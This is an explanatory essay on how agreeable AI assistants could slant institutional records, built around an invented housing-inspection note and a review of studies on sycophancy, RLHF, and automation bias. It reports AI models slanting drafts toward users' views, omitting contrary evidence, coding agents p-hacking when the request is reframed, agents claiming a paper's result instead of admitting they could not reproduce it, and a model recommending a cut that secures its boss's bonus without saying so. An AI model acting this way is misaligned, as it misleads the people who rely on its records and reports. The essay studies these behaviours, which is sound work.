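# How agreeable AI assistants could slowly corrupt institutional records and decisions

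## The concern and the argument behind it

AI assistants built on large language models now draft many of the documents that institutions keep, such as inspection notes, case summaries, minutes and database entries. Researchers have found that these assistants tend to agree with the people who use them. The concern is that an assistant will slant a draft slightly toward what its user already believes, nobody will correct it, and people who open the file years later will treat it as evidence of what happened.

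In an invented example, a housing inspector visits a flat whose landlord she already suspects of neglect. She finds damp on a bedroom wall but can't tell whether it comes from a leaking pipe, condensation or rain getting through the brickwork. She describes the visit to an AI assistant as "another neglected leak" and asks it to write up a note. The assistant's draft attributes the damp to a neglected leak. She finds nothing in it she disagrees with, and signs. The department's software copies the finding into a database field as "cause: neglect". A quarterly summary counts the case against the landlord, which raises the landlord's risk score. Eight months later, another inspector reads the file before visiting a different flat in the building. No one has lied, but the file records a cause that no one ever established.

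Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to fit its output to what the user believes or wants, at the expense of what the evidence supports. Slant is how far a draft departs from what its source material supports, in the direction of the user's view. Source material is whatever a record's makers worked from, such as a recording, a measurement, a dataset or a witness's own words. Here it is the inspector's photographs, her moisture readings and what she saw. A record is a document or data entry that an institution keeps as an account of what happened or what it decided, and that others later rely on. The signed note is a record. The quarterly summary and the risk score are derived records, because they come wholly or partly from earlier records and not from fresh source material.

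A document can be slanted without containing a false sentence. The slant can lie in its claims, its omissions, its emphasis or its verdict (the conclusion it draws from its evidence). Suppose the assistant had written only that the inspector found damp and that this landlord has a history of late repairs. Both statements could be true, but a reader who isn't told about condensation would still conclude that the landlord had neglected the property. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, found both in theory and in an experiment that information shaped by a user's hypothesis made the user more confident in that hypothesis without bringing them any closer to the truth.

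The inspector's remark makes the definition harder to apply, because what she saw in the flat is source material. If she had told the assistant that water was running from a joint the landlord had twice promised to fix, a note blaming neglect might not have been slanted. But "another neglected leak" is a conclusion, and the assistant recorded it as an observation.

### Hallucination, fraud and ordinary bias

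A hallucination is false content that a model produces without support in its input, and such errors don't consistently favour one view. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, on AI transcription tools in social work. Social workers told the researchers that the tools produced "gibberish" around names and falsely reported suicidal ideation. Someone who was in the room has a fair chance of catching these errors. Parker suggests that low-level, persistent bias in summaries, such as gender bias, might be harder to spot. Slant toward the user's own view should be harder still, because the person checking the draft already agrees with it.

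Fraud does skew records in a particular direction, and someone intends it. An inspector who makes up a leak to punish a landlord knows her record is false, and an investigator can look for her motive, whereas the inspector in the example believes what she wrote.

The ordinary bias of human authors is the closest thing to slant, and it too can run in one direction across a whole sector. A year before ChatGPT came out, the Housing Ombudsman (2021), which handles complaints about social landlords in England, reported on 410 damp and mould complaints about 142 landlords. It told landlords to stop inferring blame from residents' "lifestyle", because the causes of damp can be "many and varied". It also described as "systemic" the unfairness residents felt at what landlords told them about condensation. This reverses the inspector's story, since the settled suspicion falls on tenants. Slant differs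 from this kind of bias because the assistant supplies a ready-made conclusion. A biased inspector writing by hand puts in her own view, though the effort of writing might also have made her stop at "cause unknown".

### Why a shared direction matters

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 damp cases really come from neglect (the numbers are invented). If careless clerks misfile 50 of the neglect cases and 50 of the others, 100 files are wrong but the total is still 300. If assistants instead push 50 unclear cases into the neglect column, the total is 350. Collecting more cases doesn't correct this error. With 10,000 cases, the total would be 3,500 instead of 3,000.

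Let the error of record *i* be *b* + *u*ᵢ, where *b* is the slant that all the records share and *u*ᵢ is an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². The average of *N* records then has an expected squared error of *b*² + σ²/*N*. Adding records shrinks σ²/*N* toward zero but does not change *b*².

Language models can show the same pattern when they answer questions on their own. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million rough numerical estimates from 15 models that anyone can download. Averaging the answers of a team of thirty cut the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the errors on each question had been unbiased and independent. All 15 models overestimated on average, so pooling them did not reduce that overall bias, whereas independent biases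 would have shrunk by a factor of 3.87. Three rounds of debate between the models reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but barely changed the error they had in common. The study supports the arithmetic, but it used fairly small models with no user to please, so it can't settle whether the slants in real records point the same way.

That depends largely on the users. The same sycophantic assistant will lean toward "neglect" as the explanation when an inspector suspects landlords, and toward "lifestyle" when a housing officer suspects tenants. These slants will roughly cancel in a department's quarterly total if its staff are evenly split, but they will add up if the staff share the same suspicion. Either way, each file will mislead the next person who opens it.

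### The five premises

For agreeable assistants to corrupt an institution's records and decisions in this way, five things have to be true:

1. Assistants slant drafts toward their users' views.
2. The person who signs a draft often leaves the slant in.
3. People and systems reuse the record without its source material.
4. The slants share a direction, and they enter the records faster than anyone corrects them.
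5. Decisions turn on the slanted records.

Each premise can fail separately, and the problem in the housing case could have stopped at any of them. The assistant might have asked the inspector what she actually saw. The inspector might have struck out "neglected", though people tend to accept a machine's output too readily (automation bias). The second inspector might have gone back to the photographs and moisture readings, if the file had kept its provenance, the documented history of what the record came from and how it changed. A plumber's report might have corrected the database within a week. The risk score might have changed nothing, because the department visits every building once a year regardless, or because somebody at the review meeting questioned it. But meetings don't reliably question such scores. Cohesive groups can seek agreement at the cost of weighing alternatives, a habit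 for which the psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word "groupthink".

The argument needs all five premises to hold, so it can be much less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. They probably aren't independent, because an office too busy to read drafts closely is likely also too busy to reopen source material or correct old entries. Where one premise holds, the others become more likely. The premises are also matters of degree, and a claim that something happens "often" or "faster" could be true of one department and false of another.

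The problem can remain even if one of the premises is false. If the slants point in different directions, the institution's totals may be accurate, but inaccurate files still harm individual landlords and tenants. If no decision depends on the records today, they stay in the archive, where they could be used to build the next risk score. The assistants' agreeableness would play no part only if the first premise were false, and even then the records would contain any bias that people introduced themselves.

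### What assistants add to an old problem

Subordinates have long flattered their superiors. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed formally that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion whenever a firm relies on subjective judgments of their performance. The incentive comes from the firm's own need to get effort from its staff, so hiring people of stronger character won't remove it. A firm may even do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Institutions had slanted files long before they had AI, so a fair assessment compares the assistant with a human subordinate who has a boss to please, rather than with a perfect clerk, and asks what the assistant adds in scale, speed and uniformity.

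A flattering employee slants the papers of one or two superiors, but a tendency to flatter that is built into an AI product reaches everyone who uses it. According to Parker, 85 UK local authorities were using the same AI transcription tool in 2025.

Adoption has also been quick. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) put the share of model-assisted text in United Nations press releases at 3.1% in early 2023, 10.1% by the third quarter of that year and 13.7% a year later. These figures give an idea of how fast a large institution can take up model-assisted writing, though they are now old and cover press releases rather than case files. It is less clear how much faster individual records enter the files, because checking drafts also takes time. Some of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study spent a few minutes reviewing a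 draft, and others spent hours.

Uniformity is the most interesting of the three additions and the least certain. A human office has some agreeable people and some stubborn ones who will write "cause unknown". Assistants might lack that variety. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas the correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models substantially agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. Two models from different companies with no publicly stated relationship gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

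But those are errors of knowledge and judgment, and models differ a great deal in how much they defer to the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions along with a user's suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer. The suggestion was correct in half the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5, from the same company, 78%. So uniformity seems most likely inside an institution that gives all its staff one tool, and the choice of tool may matter a lot.

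### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers who study sycophancy disagree about what it is. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them in two ways. A model can defer to the user's position (claims and opinions) or to the user as a person (abilities and feelings), and it can do so explicitly, or implicitly through framing, omission or tone. They then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The table gives the average ratings, with examples from the invented housing case.

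| Deference to | Form | In the housing case | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Explicit | The assistant gives neglect as the cause | 1.13 |
| Position | Implicit | The assistant leaves out condensation | 1.20 |
| Person | Explicit | The assistant praises the inspector's sharp eye | 1.15 |
| Person | Implicit | The assistant avoids mentioning that her photographs are poor | 0.14 |

Almost all the respondents (94.3%) called sycophancy a significant problem, and 88.7% attributed it mainly to training on human preferences. The first figure partly reflects who responded, since 47 of the 106 had written papers in the review. Individual raters agreed little about particular behaviours, with an intraclass correlation of 0.184 where 1 would be perfect agreement, although the average over all 106 was very stable. One survey item, presenting information selectively to support the user's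 stated opinion, nearly describes slant. It scored 1.75, third highest of the 24.

Yet 44 of the 70 papers dealt with models that openly give way on a checkable fact, and only 16 with framing or omission in favour of a user's opinion. The choice of test can reverse a result. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic of the models tested on SycEval, a benchmark built on factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social validation and framing. A vendor can truthfully advertise a low sycophancy score from a test that could not detect an omission, such as a missing paragraph about condensation.

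A warm tone can also be mistaken for sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite blunt human advice so that it engaged more warmly with the reader's perspective. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, but common measures of social sycophancy still scored them as more sycophantic. The same mistake is possible with records, since a courteous note that leaves the cause of the damp open is not slanted.

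*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule that fits drafting better than most. A response is sycophantic if the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward it, and the shift weakens epistemic integrity, for example by reducing scrutiny of the premise or describing the alternatives less completely. The response doesn't have to be factually wrong. The inspector's note meets all three conditions even if a plumber later finds a neglected leak behind the wall, because nothing the inspector had gathered at the time supported the conclusion.

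The rule also leaves out motive, which is wise because the usual explanation, that models seek approval, may be wrong or incomplete. Shapira and colleagues found that a user's false claim influenced models' answers about as much when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. False claims from apparently credible outside sources influenced them more. This suggests that models give too much weight to unsupported assertions, whoever makes them. An old database entry reading "cause: neglect" might then influence the next draft more than the inspector's remark did, though the outside sources in the experiments were experts, reference works and tool results, not case files.

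The concern for records is that an assistant may defer to the user's stated or implied position in a way that makes a draft less faithful to the evidence, whatever the cause inside the model. Flattery and warmth matter only when they change what goes into the file.

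## How assistants slant drafts toward their users' views

Most tests of sycophancy use a short question and a short answer. They show that models lean toward what a user says, and developers' training methods explain part of this. Fewer experiments have looked at reports and summaries, where the amount of slant depends heavily on what the user asks for and how open the evidence is to interpretation.

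### How training can reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a large body of writing. Its developer then trains it to behave as an assistant, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to score any answer. The developer adjusts the assistant to produce answers that score higher. If raters pick agreeable answers slightly too often, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly, and training against those scores will push the assistant to agree with users.

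Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta praised the same argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public collection of human preferences on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of the rater's choice. Truthful answers also did better, and no single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about 6%.

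Reinforcement learning, the final step in Anthropic's training of Claude 2, made the model more likely to give biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues instead used the same reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contribute too.

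Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the final step makes agreement more common. In the standard model of preferences, the log-odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equal the difference between their scores, *r*(A) − *r*(B). Suppose that raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it 62% of the time (the numbers in this example are invented). The log-odds are then about 0.5, so the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher. Optimisation reweights the answers that the original model would have given. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer *y* is

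*p*′(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*)),

where *p*(*y*) is its original probability and β measures how hard the developer optimises. A model that originally agreed with the mistake 30% of the time will agree 41% of the time at β = 1 and 76% of the time at β = 4. A mild preference among raters has become a strong habit in the model.

By the same arithmetic, a reward model that favours correction reduces sycophancy. If it scores correction 0.5 higher than agreement, the rate of agreement falls from 30% to about 5% at β = 4. The reward model can favour correction even when raters favour agreement in most comparisons, because the reward gap depends on the average of the log-odds. If raters favour agreement 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average slightly favours correction.

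The shift also scales with *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the original rate of agreement. A model that almost always corrects a mistake will therefore hardly change. Optimisation has the largest effect when the model originally agreed about half the time, as it might when a damp wall has three possible causes.

Reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake on some questions and correcting it on others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting more strongly for high-scoring answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

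Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this, but an inspector who gives a thumbs-up to a draft she asked for is both writing the prompt and rating the answer.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that raters are mostly to blame. It examines three collections of human preferences, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and separates warranted agreement from unwarranted. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three collections, and this preference was often strongest when the user was right.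 When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters in one collection still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in another favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3.

Training with AI judges can also make assistants more agreeable. Some developers have a model score answers against a written rubric in place of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values they thought likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and had a model write rubrics for them. The rubric for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small model on these rubrics and other copies on rubrics for the opposite values. The first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. The difference is modest, especially since the values were chosen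 to produce one, but it was in the same direction for all 20.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the stages of training by comparing successive versions of models from four open projects. Training after the text-prediction stage made all of them more likely to agree with a user's stated preference. In the largest OLMo model, stating a preference raised agreement by 19 points before the stage that trains directly on preferences and by 42 points after it. Preference training seems to strengthen a tendency that earlier stages started.

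### How often current models agree

Parikh's main experiment tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better name, models agreed 24 percentage points more often than when the user asked neutrally. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. The inspector's phrase "another neglected leak" likewise tells the model what the user already thinks. But neither cat name is wrong, and a model that endorses a choice the user has already made may be giving the user what they want. The experiment therefore shows how readily models follow a user's view, but it is weak evidence of how often they mislead users.

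Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 models that anyone can download on questions with a single right answer. All of them became less accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer. The most damaging wording presented the opinion as shared, by telling the model what "we think" and then asking what "we" think. It cut average accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Claims of expertise or authority made much less difference. Some models may have taken the question literally and reported the group's opinion, which would exaggerate the effect. The finding is still relevant to institutions because people who write on behalf of a department often say "we".

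Some models give undeserved agreement far more often than others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw it out and found rates from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models. Adding a stored profile of the user raised the rate in every model. Models also gave in more often to users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% on average) than to users who seemed open to it (14.0%). An inspector with a settled suspicion would belong to the first group.

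Measuring how often sycophancy happens in ordinary use requires real conversations rather than messages written to provoke it. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, which studied conversations in which people asked its assistant Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. On both subjects the assistant often has little to go on besides the user's own account, as when it drafts an inspection note from someone's remarks. But the classifier looked for things like whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was proportionate to merit, so it could miss cases where Claude left something out.

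### What slant looks like in a document

Suppose the inspector's moisture readings are high along an outside wall and normal near the pipes. The assistant could slant the note by falsely claiming that the readings show a leaking pipe, or by reporting the high readings and omitting the normal ones. It could also give every reading and correctly conclude that the cause is unknown, but slant the tone by calling the damp "appalling" and "entirely predictable". Or it could set out all the readings fairly and then conclude that the landlord had neglected the flat.

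Some of these are easier to catch than others. Anyone with the readings can refute the false claim, but a reader who has only the note can't tell what it omits. The unsupported verdict is the easiest to spot from the note alone, because the evidence against it is on the same page. It is also the part most likely to be passed on without that evidence, since the database field holds only "cause: neglect".

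### Claims and tone

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, measured factual errors and changes of tone separately. They gave an unnamed model summaries of statistical results and asked it to explain what the data showed. The results followed one of four patterns: a real effect, an apparent effect with another explanation, a reliable finding of no effect, and a sample too small to tell. The instruction asked for a neutral account, an honest one, the strongest case that the findings mattered, or the harshest possible criticism. They collected 30 responses for each of the 16 combinations, 480 in all. A judge model then compared each response with the correct interpretation.

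The table gives the percentage of responses with a factual error, followed by the percentage with a shift in tone.

| Pattern in the data | Neutral | Honest | Strongest case | Harshest criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 3 / 47 | 97 / 100 |
| Apparent effect, other explanation | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 83 |
| Reliable finding of no effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 90 | 7 / 100 |
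| Sample too small to tell | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 100 / 97 | 70 / 100 |

Three of the 16 combinations accounted for 80 of the 88 factual errors. Tone changed much more widely. Harsh instructions altered it in at least 83% of responses whatever the data contained, while asking for the strongest case hardly affected it when the results had an obvious alternative explanation.

All of this pressure came from explicit instructions. A user who tells a model to "focus exclusively on weaknesses" should expect a hostile report. But 29 of 30 responses also concluded that a solid effect was doubtful, which was not part of the instruction. They cited reasons such as the sample size or the suspicious uniformity of the results. An assistant can therefore distort a file without flattering anyone, for example by writing the harsh report that an inspector who suspects landlords may well want.

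Flattery also doesn't explain the combination in which every response was wrong. The user had asked for the strongest case that the findings mattered. Most responses declined to claim an effect but presented the study as a credible finding of no effect, which its 24 observations could not establish. This error went in the opposite direction from what the user wanted.

The judge's labels should also be read with caution. By Balani and Panda's definition, a response counts as a shift in tone only if its factual conclusion is right, yet the judge labeled nearly every response in the two worst combinations as both a shift in tone and a factual error. The counts of factual errors are easier to interpret. Under every instruction, the responses about the apparent effect with another explanation, 120 in total, contained no factual errors. A concrete reason for doubt in the source material seems to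 have kept the model from changing its conclusion, and a moisture reading that points to condensation might do the same for an inspection note.

### Verdicts that leave the numbers alone

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separated the effect of a belief from the effect of an instruction. They used Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT 5.5. Both are coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own programs. Each agent tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed. It planned the analysis, ran it and wrote a conclusion 20 times under each of three prompts. The first prompt was neutral. The second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and supported tougher immigration laws. The third told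 it to try defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code: runs finding support | Codex: runs finding support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to seek support | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief changed which methods the agents chose but did not detectably change their estimates or verdicts. The instruction to seek support raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts favouring the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, while its estimates stayed much the same. The average share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%.

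Claude Code mostly reached the conclusion it was asked to support by leaving out the standard for judging the results. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans set a rule in advance, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six coefficients were negative and significant. Under the instruction to seek support, 12 plans had no such rule, and at least 10 of those runs ended with a verdict in favour of the hypothesis. Nine of the neutral plans also had no rule, but only two of those runs ended that way, so the missing rule allowed a favourable verdict but wasn't enough to produce one. Someone who checked the calculations would have found little wrong. A note that gives accurate moisture readings but doesn't say what counts as "neglect" has the same weakness.

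The result for the stated belief is reassuring, but twenty runs are too few to rule out a real rise from 10% to 25%. The prompt also gave the belief to the agent as part of its role, whereas a sycophantic assistant responds to a belief that the user holds. Among the human researchers, teams with anti-immigration views produced slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams did, but the same number in each group, two of 24, declared the hypothesis supported. On this task, then, the assigned belief had no more visible effect on the agents' verdicts than real beliefs had on the researchers' verdicts.

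The wording of an instruction can matter more than its purpose. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026), as summarised by Balani and Panda, describes an experiment in which two coding agents analysed four published political science datasets that showed little or no effect. P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. The agents refused direct requests for significant results and treated them as scientific misconduct, but they carried out the same search when the prompt described it as a way of reporting uncertainty. Results were inflated most where the research design left the most choices open. A manager could make the second kind of request in good faith, for example by asking for the upper end of what the evidence might support.

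AI agents can also slant a report toward an expected answer without being asked to. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave earlier versions of the same two agents ten tasks that lacked the data or code needed to finish them. Both agents recognised this every time. When the researchers added the published paper to the folder, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to report the paper's number instead of saying they couldn't reproduce it. The agents were deferring to a document rather than a user, but they still made false claims that matched what was already on file.

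### Leaning toward the boss

An AI assistant in an office may know whom it works for without knowing what that person thinks. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested whether knowing whom it works for is enough to affect its advice. Eight models from eight companies recommended how much a fictional firm should spend on an investment. The model was told in two sentences that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Another document showed that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast either just cleared that target or missed it by $30,000.

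Two of the three investments, a research programme and a marketing campaign, counted against operating income, so cutting them could secure the bonus. The third, an equipment purchase, did not affect operating income and served as a placebo. All the models had instructions to be objective.

Over 5,757 trials, models that reported to the chief executive cut the two relevant budgets by an extra 8.1 percentage points when the forecast missed the target. Some of that could be ordinary caution about a shortfall, since models that reported to the auditor also cut an extra 4.3 points. Loyalty might explain the 3.8-point difference, but that difference is statistically weak (one-sided *p* = 0.065). When the chief executive is compared with the board and auditor combined, the difference is 4.2 points (*p* = 0.027). The placebo showed no detectable effect under any reporting line.

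A follow-up with four of the models gives somewhat better evidence. All four reported to the chief executive, and So and Imas changed only who would receive the bonus. The extra cut was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the supervisor and 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

Three of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini, showed no positive effect. After pilot runs, So and Imas chose the panel to include models they expected to respond more strongly and less strongly, so its average doesn't estimate how common the behaviour is. The models are also several generations old. The experiment makes it plausible that a reporting line can slant advice, and an explicit warning about the bonus reduced the effect. But it is weak evidence about the assistants that offices use now.

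One of its transcripts illustrates omission well. The model calculated in its reasoning that dropping the research programme would earn the chief executive the bonus, and added that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. It then recommended dropping the programme, citing reasons such as the lead chemist's departure. A short recommendation has to leave things out, and the transcript does not prove that the model meant to hide anything. But a later reader of the recommendation would not know that the model had considered the bonus.

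### When it is legitimate to fit a draft to its user

Every summary leaves something out, and different readers need different things. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models summarise 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions for people in different roles, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. They scored the summaries from one model, OpenAI's o1, for bias on a scale from 0 to 10, based on what each left out compared with a neutral summary from a law blog. Summaries for judges averaged about 6.5, those for prosecutors 0.1 higher, and those for defence lawyers and lawyers in private disputes 0.5 to 0.6 higher.

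Even the judge's version scored 6.5, so much of the score probably reflects ordinary differences between two short summaries, and the role added only a little. Cho and colleagues also tracked which facts and arguments from the decisions appeared in the summaries. The facts and arguments included tended to favour the assigned role, even when the prompt asked for balance.

The prompts followed the duties Swiss law sets for each role. Defence lawyers must emphasise what helps their clients, prosecutors must consider the evidence on both sides, and judges must be impartial. A one-sided summary could therefore meet a defence lawyer's duty but breach a prosecutor's.

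A one-sided legal brief is acceptable because its readers know which side wrote it, and the judge also reads the other side's brief. But readers take a housing inspector's note as the department's account of what was in the flat, and nobody has the job of writing the landlord's version. An assistant can therefore reasonably help the inspector write a forceful letter demanding repairs, but it should not carry the letter's argument over into the note. Changing the length or vocabulary of either document to suit the reader does no harm, but false claims are wrong in both.

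The distinction is harder to maintain when a document is reused for another purpose. A clerk may put a brief in the case file, and a system may later copy "facts" from it into a database that doesn't record who wrote them. Slanted drafts can hurt even an advocate. A defence lawyer wants a brief that argues for her client, but the assistant serves her badly if it leaves the worst evidence out of the private memo she uses to prepare for trial.

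The inspector may know more than the assistant does. If she has seen 40 of this landlord's flats, an assistant that strips out her judgement would throw away information. Agreement is not a fault when the user is right, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues insist. The assistant can include her judgement without deferring to it, by writing that she suspects neglect, giving her reasons and recording that she found no source for the damp. Her opinion then goes into the file as an opinion, and a later reader can decide how much weight to give it.

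### How far the premise holds for the strongest models

Greater capability helps with only part of the problem. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, distinguish a model's capacity to reach correct conclusions from the stability of those conclusions when irrelevant cues change. A model that can find the correct answer itself has less need to rely on the user's, and Seo and colleagues found that larger models adopted wrong suggestions less often. That ability doesn't help when a model is drafting something like an inspection note that has no correct answer for it to find.

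In Parikh's study, older models tended to agree a little more when the user asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked neutrally. Among the newest models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 points less often with "right?" than with the neutral question, and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. But this resistance depends on the wording. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often with "right?" but 14 points more often with "maybe?". GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often with "right?" but 48 points more often when the user said they had already decided. Developers may have trained these models to resist a familiar way of fishing for agreement, or the models may be judging the request in some other way that happens to correlate with its wording. Either way, a company that tested its assistant only with "right?" would wrongly think it had solved the problem.

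Strong models also differ from one another. In experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted users' suggestions at very different rates. Codex barely responded to an instruction that greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts. So the premise that assistants slant drafts toward their users' views may hold for one product and largely fail for another of similar ability.

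The evidence on recent models in general supports a weaker version of the premise. Some will slant a verdict when a user asks for support, and almost all agree more readily with a plainly stated preference on matters of judgement. No good evidence shows that a stated belief alone changes the conclusion of a full statistical analysis. The inspector's note is closer to the cat's name than to the statistical analysis in one important way, because several answers are defensible and nothing in the material settles which to choose. Slant is therefore likely in some notes of this kind, but how often it happens is unknown because none of these experiments had a current model draft the same case note for users with opposite suspicions.

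## Why human review may leave the slant in place

The argument's second premise is that the person who signs a slanted draft often leaves the slant in. Many institutions count on that person to remove it before it does much harm. The assistant produces a draft, an employee checks it, and only the approved version goes on file.

### Automation bias and three similar habits

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, as the inspector does when she signs a note blaming a neglected leak. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the output left it out. If the draft never mentions condensation, the inspector may not think to add it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, applies this distinction to people who edit machine-written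 text.

Three other habits can lead a reviewer to sign off on a slanted record. Anchoring means staying too close to the first figure or idea one sees, whoever supplied it. Complacency means no longer checking a system closely because it has usually worked. Confirmation bias means favouring information that fits one's existing beliefs and discounting the rest.

If an inspector has no view of her own and accepts "neglect" because the software produced it, she shows automation bias. If she doubts the word but only softens it to "probable neglect", the draft has anchored her. If she no longer opens the photographs because the last fifty notes were fine, she is complacent. If she reads the draft carefully and finds it convincing because she suspected the landlord before she arrived, she shows confirmation bias, and she might have found the same words just as convincing from a colleague.

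### What people do with wrong output

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct grade.

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
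|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group gave the correct grade more than twice as often as the least experienced group, but was still wrong more than half the time.

Those were errors of commission, but AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of errors of omission. Readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at those cases less. This suggests that reviewers may also miss what a note leaves out. If the note doesn't mention condensation, a reviewer may spend less time on the part of the photograph that would show it.

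In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), 223 physicians and nurses judged from photographs whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. They made 1,338 decisions with AI advice. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, which would take someone from 50% correct to 91%, and wrong advice lowered accuracy. The advice had more influence than experience, qualifications or skill, but its overall effect compared with unaided judgement was unclear. An earlier paper on the wound task, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking et al.), mentions that the researchers had not warned participants that the advice could be wrong. Office workers have usually been warned, so the effect might be smaller among them.

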